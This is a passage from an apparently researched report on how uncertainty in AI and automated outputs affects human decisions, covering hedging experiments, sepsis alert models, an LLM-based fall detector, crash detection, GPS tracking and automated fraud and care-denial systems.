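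The size of the overestimate is harder to apply elsewhere. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. Someone used to better performance would guess too high. The experiment measured what people believed about the answers, and people with a better estimate don't always act differently.

### Words and numbers

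Words such as "likely" have no fixed probability, and small differences in wording can change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often readers would rely on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Words before the answer | Readers who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
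| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 points, which few writers would expect. Some of that gap could be chance, because the percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance.

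"Most likely" is a particular problem for incident reports because it can be accurate for a leading cause that is probably wrong. The four-cause report uses it correctly for the medical episode, which is more probable than any of the other three causes. But the readers in this table relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", so a report that ranks its causes only in words could leave readers almost as confident as a confident narrative would.

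Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but Kim, Liao and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts misread numerical statements of uncertainty, and other research in which people preferred words and found them more intuitive. A number also needs a clear definition. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), one AI verdict on a claim about windmills was "False", with a certainty of 31%. The figure measured the model's uncertainty between "True" and "False", which few readers would guess. If it were the probability that the claim was false, "True" would be the better verdict.

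The 208 participants still used the AI's verdict more often when its stated certainty was above 50% (62.6% of the time) than when it was below (46.5%). The researchers had balanced the claims so that high and low certainty appeared equally often with right and wrong verdicts, which meant that stated certainty here did not indicate whether the AI was right. People's willingness to act on stated certainty is encouraging if a system's probabilities are good, but it also means that bad probabilities could mislead them.

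None of these experiments directly compares words with numbers for the same probability. Two come fairly close, because Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) modelled the medical questions and measures in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* on those of Kim, Liao and colleagues. One group in the 2026 study saw a percentage score for the uncertainty of each whole answer. The score made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI or to accuracy, which was 61.7% with the score and 65.7% without it.

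First-person words helped in the first experiment and a number did not help in the second, but these results don't show that words work better. The scores in the second experiment came from a model that may have been overconfident, while the first experiment added doubt to half of the answers regardless of the model's confidence. The participants and the AI's answers also differed. A report can combine words and numbers, as in "most likely a medical episode (55%)", and some professions define the probability range that each word stands for.

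### Showing where the doubt lies

A single score for a whole report may hide which part is doubtful. In the van report, the braking is almost certain and its cause is much less certain, so marking the uncertainty of each claim might help. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people in four groups. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw each word shaded in red according to the model's uncertainty when generating it. The fourth saw a diagram of the AI's argument, with a percentage for the main claim and for each point that supported or opposed it.

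The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% when no uncertainty was shown). Agreement with right answers rose from about 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong ones from about 52% to 57%. This may be because a page with only a few red words looks reassuring. A low probability for a word also doesn't necessarily mean that the claim is doubtful, because the probability may just be split between synonyms such as "van" and "vehicle".

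People who saw the diagram, by contrast, agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no uncertainty, but they checked its answers less. They clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI's response more often.

The researchers suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. But accuracy did not improve (64.6%, compared with 65.7%), as it should have if the diagram had helped them assess the answer well. The reduced checking did not make them measurably less accurate either. The questions were hard, and people who searched the web could still get them wrong. JustDiag! also breaks a cause into claims for and against it, so an engineer using it or a similar design may treat the layout as a substitute for opening the logs.

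Warren and colleagues tested written explanations of why an AI was uncertain. Each participant judged eight claims and could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Everyone saw the verdict and its certainty as a number, and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, for example because the documents conflicted. A second group read an explanation of the verdict instead, and a third got no explanation, just a sentence repeating the verdict and its certainty.

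People used the AI's wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time after reading an explanation of its uncertainty, 39.5% after reading an explanation of the verdict, and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant, although they were in the direction a supporter of stated uncertainty would hope for. Use of right verdicts followed the same order, at 71.4%, 76.1% and 72.8%. Some readers found the uncertainty explanations confusing. The published example about windmills lists which phrases raised or lowered the AI's certainty, and it takes some effort to connect that list to the question of whether windmills generate as much energy as it takes to build them.

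Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. They did so 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% with the uncertainty explanation and 57% with the verdict explanation. Skipping documents may be a reasonable way to save time when an explanation summarizes them accurately, but readers need to open them to find out when it doesn't. Some participants did this, and one wrote that reading the explanations had helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic."

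The evidence was also unusually easy to reach, just one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. A claims handler is more likely to check a motion record that opens inside the report than one stored in another system.

### When doubt costs more than it saves

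A hedge can also lead readers to reject good advice. Whether hedging helps overall depends on how often the AI is right, because a hedge can prevent overreliance only when the AI is wrong. The table uses the published rates to estimate how accurate the AI must be before the losses from hedging outweigh the gains. The first two rows compare answers with and without a hedge within the same group, and the third compares puzzle explanations with probabilities.

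| Change | Reader accuracy when the AI was right | Reader accuracy when the AI was wrong | The change stops paying when the AI's accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a first-person hedge | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% | 74% |
| Adding an impersonal hedge | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% | 57% |
| Replacing an explanation with probabilities | 84.2% → 75.8% | 16.2% → 37.5% | 72% |

When the AI hedges in the first person, readers lose 3.0 points if it is right and gain 8.4 if it is wrong. The losses and gains cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0)). This figure is rough because the underlying rates are uncertain and people would probably behave differently with a better AI. But the experiments used AIs that were wrong 40–50% of the time, which made expressing doubt look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI.

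Readers would reject fewer right explanations for each wrong one they correct if software hedged only the explanations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 reports and readers respond as they did to the first-person hedges. If it hedged every report, readers would reject about 27 right explanations and correct about 8 wrong ones. If it hedged only 100 reports, half of them wrong, readers would reject 1 or 2 right explanations and correct about 4 wrong ones. Selective hedging works only if the software is good at separating wrong explanations from right ones.

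These calculations treat both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong explanation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the first-person hedge remains worthwhile until the AI is right about 97% of the time. A claims handler deciding whether to deny a claim as staged is in roughly this position. For the dispatcher, rejecting a right explanation is the worse mistake. If "I'm not sure, but it may be a medical episode" made her hold back an ambulance, the hedge could do serious harm, because she should send one even when the probability of a medical episode is as low as 2%.

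A vague hedge makes readers more likely to ignore an explanation, while a probability lets each reader apply their own threshold for acting on it. The experiments didn't test this advantage, because they scored all wrong answers equally and gave participants no such threshold.

Stated doubt can also slow people down. Participants shown impersonal hedges spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged question and 1.84 minutes on an unhedged one, a difference of about 23 seconds. The increase with first-person hedges was smaller and not significant. A 23-second delay could matter to a dispatcher, though hardly to an insurer. Confident text isn't necessarily quicker to use. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only when the full text had appeared.

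First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that sells reporting software therefore has a commercial reason to remove the hedges, even if they help readers catch errors.

Whether stated uncertainty makes people check more or less depends on how it is stated. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The argument diagram and the written explanations of uncertainty reduced checking. A short warning seems to lead some readers to check the evidence, while readers given a detailed explanation of the uncertainty can rely on that instead.

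### From volunteers to professionals

These participants were mostly online workers and students. Professionals such as clinicians and fraud investigators know the subject, have handled similar cases and are responsible for the result, so they might catch more errors but also reject more good advice. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. If professionals are more confident, stating uncertainty would have less overreliance to correct and would more easily lead them to reject good advice.

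The closest evidence on skilled readers comes from quiz competitions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams with AI assistants. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two assistants with confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. Unlike many volunteers in the other experiments, these players lost more by ignoring the AI than by trusting it.

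The players most needed the assistant's confidence scores when their team disagreed with it, but choosing between the two answers by those scores worked little better than chance. A score can look good overall because both sides get the easy questions right, yet be useless on the hard ones. An insurer should therefore check its software's probabilities separately on files where the claims handler disagreed with the report.

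When one assistant supported a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially likely to make this mistake. An investigator who already suspects fraud could react the same way to a second report that repeats the first one's conclusion, especially if both rely on the same evidence.

The competition also supports making explanations checkable. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. In an incident report, the equivalent would be to cite the line in the driver-assistance log that counts against a medical episode. The features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, did not predict whether it was right.

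Quiz players are still a limited guide to professional work. They quickly find out whether they were right, and with practice their wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, whereas a claims handler may never learn what caused a crash. Most of the other experiments lasted about 20 to 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop noticing hedges after several hundred reports. Some also excluded many participants for failing quality checks (the experiment on first-person and impersonal hedges excluded 252 of 656 responses), so those who remained were probably more attentive than someone reading reports at the end of a night shift.

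Professionals' agreement with a report isn't enough to show that it helped them. The two physicians who reviewed Sentinel's emergency case could see its reasoning, so we can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion without it. In a fairer test, researchers would use closed cases with known causes and randomly give each claims handler or clinician the confident narrative, the four-cause report or the evidence alone. They would then score the decisions, penalizing a missed emergency or a wrongly denied claim much more than an unnecessary check.

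## Alerts in hospitals and in safety systems

A nurse who gets a sepsis warning has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor, and unlike the volunteers in the experiments, she is deciding about a real patient. Hospitals have used such warnings long enough to know how often they are wrong and, in a few cases, whether patients did better. Most of these systems give a risk score and perhaps a few reasons, not a full explanation of the patient's decline, but their records still show what happens when staff have to act on a machine's output during a shift.

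### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of patients, according to a summary by NHLBI, a US government research institute.

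On these figures, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, of whom two or three had sepsis. A patient's chance of having sepsis was 6.6% overall, about 12% with an alert, and still 5.4% without one. Wong and colleagues also found that only 7% of all sepsis cases were patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. As with the Texas crash narratives, measured accuracy depended heavily on how the right answer was defined.

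### A model that can decline to answer

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can abstain. It compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble those examples closely enough, perhaps because many lab results are missing, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score.

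In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients. The algorithm withheld about 20% of its predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Only about 1% of sepsis patients had every prediction withheld during the period when a warning would have been useful.

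COMPOSER raised 77–85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, but it also differed from them in ways other than abstention, so abstention may not account for the whole reduction. In intensive care, it raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's model. In the emergency department, the two had almost the same rate (0.047 and 0.05 false alarms per patient-hour), but the published figures imply that Epic's model caught only about half of the cases, compared with 80% for COMPOSER.

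Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. The alert the hospitals later installed fires only on high scores, so neither kind of patient triggers it. The researchers suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too many missing results could trigger a prompt to order blood tests. A nurse can act on that prompt more easily than on the word "indeterminate".

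### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a high-scoring patient, an alert warned of severe sepsis and listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

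The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor about 55% of the time and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering. Their responses stayed much the same over nearly five months.

Of the 1,152 patients with sepsis in that period, 9.5% died in hospital. The statistical forecast without COMPOSER, based on earlier months, was 11.4%, so the estimated benefit was 22 lives. Clinicians gave the full set of recommended treatments to 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

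A before-and-after study can't show what would have happened in the same months without the alert. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. That forecast is reasonable because the alert launched in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but nobody can check it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses also had training before the launch, which may have helped patients whether or not an alert fired.

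By a rough estimate, the alerts alone probably didn't save 22 lives. In earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts in the emergency department were correct. At that rate, the roughly 1,100 alerts after the launch would have included about 225 patients with sepsis, of whom about 26 would have died at the forecast rate. Preventing 22 of those 26 deaths would be an unusually large effect. Perhaps the alerts were correct much more often in practice, or the flagged patients were much sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also mention that part of the drop in deaths may have come from staff paying more attention to sepsis in general.

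The definition of sepsis could also have made the result look better. It required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. If alerts led doctors to treat milder cases, counting those patients would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but winter could explain the rise, and the patients in the two periods were about equally ill when sepsis began.

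The researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They also didn't test a version of COMPOSER without the indeterminate label, so the study can't show that abstention saved lives.

Randomized trials would answer more of these questions. Boussina and colleagues cite a small one of Epic's sepsis score at a single centre. Patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital, so a fairly inaccurate alert may still help if it gets somebody to the bedside sooner.

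### The newer Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own patients. The new version did better than the original at all four, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on deaths.

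The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The scores aren't probabilities, although their range of 0 to 100 makes them easy to mistake for percentages.

Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients had no usable score before they met the definition of sepsis. A nurse who sees no alert in that hour can't assume the patient doesn't have sepsis.

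In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. The table compares the main results. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

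| Model and setting | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model, Michigan | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Epic's second model, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Epic's second model, Boston | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| COMPOSER, emergency department tests | 0.94 | 80% | 13–21% |

At least 74% of alerts were false in every row, mainly because sepsis is rare, as emergencies were in the Sentinel test. Small differences between rows mean little, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave 60% and 80%, and the studies defined sepsis and counted alerts differently.

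The Epic figures count each hospital stay once, but staff see every alert. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people who get many false alarms to respond more slowly or stop responding. Even careful people can develop it. If an alert is right only 4% of the time, a nurse who ignores it will usually be correct, and each false alarm gives her another reason to ignore the next.

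By the threshold rule, she should still check the patient if missing sepsis is more than 24 times as bad as a wasted check. But the twentieth check in a shift takes her away from patients who need her, so sepsis must be more likely to justify it. Sending more alerts can therefore make each one less worth answering, even if their accuracy stays the same.

Nurses who received COMPOSER's alerts kept responding to them, perhaps because each nurse saw fewer than two a month. The study didn't vary the number of alerts, so it can't confirm that this was the reason.

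Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the load. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the rest were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute in Boston, the AUC for separate predictions fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms triggered the mute, which then silenced later alerts just when the patient was about to develop sepsis.

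That result comes from one hospital group and may not hold elsewhere, but the risk is easy to see. COMPOSER also sent no further alerts for eight hours after a nurse answered "no infection suspected". A safer rule might mute repeat alerts based on the same evidence but allow a new one when a lab result arrives or the score rises sharply.

### A fall out of view

A false alarm can lead people to switch off a home safety device. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested a language model for judging whether someone has fallen, as part of an alarm for older people who live alone. A thermal camera and a microphone run all the time. When they pick up a suspicious sound or movement, the system sends a short clip to the model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model reports a fall, a voice in the room asks, "Are you okay?"

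The researchers first tested the model on 438 staged falls from a public laboratory dataset. It detected none of the falls from bed, which looked much like lying down, but it detected 67% of the others. It raised no false alarms on 499 clips of people doing other things, such as walking or getting up from the floor.

The next test used 98.2 hours of recordings from an occupied bedroom. During 76 hours of ordinary life, the model reviewed 395 clips and raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2 a day. It caught only four of the nine staged falls visible on camera.

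Many of the misses came from one sentence in the prompt, which required the model to be "very certain" and added that going out of view, for example behind furniture, does not count as a fall. The researchers had written this sentence for a camera that stood low behind a bed, where an earlier prompt had also led to reports of people who lay down on purpose. The table shows the results after they removed the sentence.

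| Test | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory falls caught, two people held out for testing | 69% | 83% |
| Home falls in view of the camera | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Home falls with the landing hidden | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Deliberate lie-downs reported as falls | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| False alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips | 0 | 0 |

The sampled clips produced no false alarms with or without the cautious sentence, so they do not show that it kept false alarms near zero. The sample covers only about 14 hours, so the true rate without the sentence could still be several a day. On the evidence available, the sentence prevented two false reports of falls when people lay down deliberately, but it caused the system to miss 18 of the 24 staged falls.

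In 16 of the 20 home falls the model missed, its written reason mentioned a loss of balance or a collapse. The system acted only on the model's yes-or-no verdict, so it never used that information. Junca and Junca recommend asking the model for observations, such as where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and using ordinary code to decide how to respond.

"Very certain" is also too high a standard for asking somebody a question. If leaving a person on the floor is 200 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the system should ask whenever the probability of a fall exceeds about 0.5%. Unnecessary questions become more of a nuisance with repetition, though. A conventional detector trained on the laboratory falls caught every fall by the two people held out for testing, but in the home it would have raised 14 false alarms a day, which few households would put up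 with.

The test has other limits. Younger adults staged all the falls, and the nine visible home falls took place on one afternoon. The researchers founded the company that makes the system. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since three successive Gemini versions, given the same instructions, detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the same laboratory falls.

The model also failed to flag anyone who was already on the floor when the clip began, including a person who had stayed down for about 20 minutes. The prompt was only about the moment of collapse, but for an older person living alone, a long wait on the floor may be more dangerous than the collapse.

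### When a phone calls for help

Apple added automatic crash calls to iPhones in 2022. If the sensors suggest a severe crash, the phone sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services unless the owner cancels in time. A recorded voice reports that the owner has been in a severe car crash and isn't responding to the phone, and gives the location.

The second half of that message is well worded, because a phone can detect "not responding to the phone," unlike "unresponsive" in the van's confident narrative. But the message states the severe crash as fact when it is an inference.

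In the first winter of Apple's crash detection, dispatchers near American ski resorts received many false crash calls from the phones of skiers who were unhurt and hadn't noticed the alarm. Roller coasters also set off false calls. Apple adjusted the detection in software updates in late 2022 and early 2023. A less sensitive detector also misses more real crashes, so a drop in false calls wouldn't by itself prove that the system had improved.

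The location can help a dispatcher judge such a call. A severe car crash is much less likely on a ski slope than on a motorway, so the same sensor reading is less likely to indicate one there. But an injured skier may still need help, so the dispatcher has reason to call back before dismissing the alert.

### A default action with the uncertainty attached

A time-critical report has to work for somebody who reads only the first line. It can do this by opening with a *default action*, which is what to do if there is no time to check anything. For the van, it might read:

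> Send an ambulance now. The driver may have had a medical episode (55%) and has not answered two calls. Nobody has looked inside the cab. Cancel only if someone at the scene confirms that the driver is unhurt.

The first sentence follows from the dispatcher's 2% threshold, and the rest describes what would justify overriding it. The default has to suit the reader, so a claims handler with the same evidence should get "do not deny the claim on this evidence" instead.

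Defaults can also come in steps, with a minor action at a low probability and a more disruptive one only after a check. In an example with invented figures, a fall alarm detects someone dropping behind a bed, estimates a 10% chance of a fall, and prompts the person to confirm that they are okay. Of people who have fallen, 90% give no reassuring answer, compared with 5% of those who haven't. If there is no reassuring answer, the chance of a fall rises to 67%, and the system should call for help. A reassuring answer lowers the chance to about 1%. The question takes a few seconds and distinguishes falls from other movements far better than a second look at the clip would.

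*HomeEmergency* (Mullen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a home robot that works in a similar way. When it hears a thud, it goes to the most likely room and looks for a fallen person before calling the emergency services, because the noise may have come from a falling box.

Sepsis treatment also has graded defaults. The 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of intensive care specialists, recommend antibiotics within an hour if sepsis is probable. If it is only possible and the patient isn't in shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate first. Because the time limit depends on how certain the doctor is, stating uncertainty doesn't have to delay urgent treatment. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) uses COMPOSER's score to sort patients into these two groups.

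The main risk of including a default action in an alert is that people follow it and ignore the rest of the alert. None of the sepsis or fall studies compared alerts with and without a default action, so the argument for including one is based largely on threshold calculations. The argument is strongest when delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, such as sending an ambulance that can turn back. It is much weaker when the action would harm someone if the report is wrong.

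### When the report is about the person wearing the sensor

People monitored by a system also have to act on its output, often without seeing it. For *Living Inside the Black Box*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people who had worn mandatory tracking devices, mostly GPS ankle monitors, under China's community corrections system. A recorded boundary crossing could lead to a warning or lost points. The wearers didn't know how much error the system tolerated or how staff judged an ambiguous record.

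One man walked around outside his front door and later found that the record showed him slightly outside the permitted area. Nobody had told him that GPS positions drift, and he eventually worked it out himself. Other wearers ran their own tests. One stood still at the boundary to see how far the dot on his phone would move, and another spent a day timing how long the battery lasted.

Twenty of the 24 restricted themselves more than the rules required. They came home well before curfew or avoided streets near the boundary, and one took a ten-minute detour to avoid a street he was allowed to use. After the device came off, some were still calculating where they could go.

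Such caution can be sensible. Suppose GPS errors towards the boundary follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A person standing 20 metres inside the boundary has a 2.3% chance that a single reading will fall outside. With a reading every minute and independent errors, the chance of at least one false crossing in an hour is about 75%. For a person 40 metres inside, the hourly chance is about 0.2%. These figures are rough because real GPS errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. But a wearer who doesn't know the size of the error can't tell how far inside the boundary to stay to avoid a false crossing.

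The record "left the permitted area at 19:04" has the same flaw as the confident narrative about the van, because it doesn't state how uncertain the reading is. Recording "one reading 8 metres outside, typical error 10 metres, next reading inside" would give the wearer and the supervising officer a reason to doubt that a violation took place. Meng and colleagues recommend showing wearers the estimated accuracy of readings, explaining ambiguous alerts and giving people a way to contest them.

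The researchers couldn't determine from the interviews how often drift led to punishment, because they had no system logs and didn't speak to supervising staff. One argument against telling wearers too much is that someone who knows the exact tolerance could use it to stray. Four of the 24 used what they had learned to move more freely, but said they stayed within the limits. Meng and colleagues propose giving wearers practical guidance without the detailed enforcement rules. A system could do this by showing wearers the likely error in each reading but not the distance at which staff start to investigate.

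## Insurance and fraud decisions

Unlike a dispatcher or a nurse, an insurer or benefits agency can usually spend days or weeks on a doubtful case, and the person under suspicion can send in documents or appeal. But a wrong denial can still do lasting harm. Given the costs assumed for the van, the claims handler should deny the claim as staged only if the probability of staging is above about 95%. Some large systems have produced accusations based on much weaker evidence.

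### How a wage mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state designed it to run "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS decided fraud cases with no human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Government Technology reports, and some of those cases dated back to 2007.

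According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), MiDAS sent a questionnaire when a claimant's statements conflicted with other records, to resolve the conflict and any possible "intentional misrepresentation". The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, alleged that the system automatically found fraud if a person didn't reply within ten days, and that many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked.

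The agency's own arithmetic often caused the conflict. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports wages of $6,500 for the quarter. The agency spreads that evenly over the 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she appears to have worked in all eight weeks of her claim, although everything she told the agency was true.

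Averaging produces the same conflict for her as for somebody who worked while claiming. Among people who had a job earlier in the quarter, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the conflict provides almost no evidence of whether they committed fraud.

An unanswered questionnaire is also weak evidence of fraud, because honest people have plenty of reasons not to answer a message on a website they have stopped using. In an invented example where 80% of dishonest claimants and 60% of honest ones fail to reply, silence raises a 7% chance of fraud to only about 9%.

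### What the reviews found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, it found the system wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state unemployment agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while the system ran without human backup. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

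The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Partway through, it had upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement certainly didn't prevent enough errors. It may have prevented some, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

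Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have worked while claiming benefits. The reversal rate measures how often the agency lacked the evidence for its finding (epistemic overreach), which is not exactly how often it accused an honest person.

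Even weak evidence of fraud can justify asking a question. If an unnecessary request for weekly wages is one-twentieth as bad as missing a fraud, the agency should send a request whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5%. A 7% chance is therefore enough for a request but far below the 95% needed for an accusation, yet MiDAS used the same conflict as grounds for both.

Many people also had trouble contesting the finding. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

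Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

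### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay. It does this by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

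A forecast of how long a patient will need care doesn't explain an incident, but a single figure can mislead in the same way as a confident narrative. Suppose similar patients need 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 7 days. If the number of days follows a bell curve, about one in four patients will need more than 25. A reviewer who sees only "20 days" can't tell whether a patient who is still unwell on day 24 is unusual.

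The plaintiffs, who are patients and the families or estates of patients, allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of a doctor's judgement to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, which is about five hours for a 20-day estimate. Staff would have almost no room to depart from the estimate if the target applied to each patient, but much more if it applied to the average of many patients.

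UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The company said its medical directors make them under Medicare's criteria, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, called the tool "a guide" for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need.

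No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Federal law blocked most of the claims, but two survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

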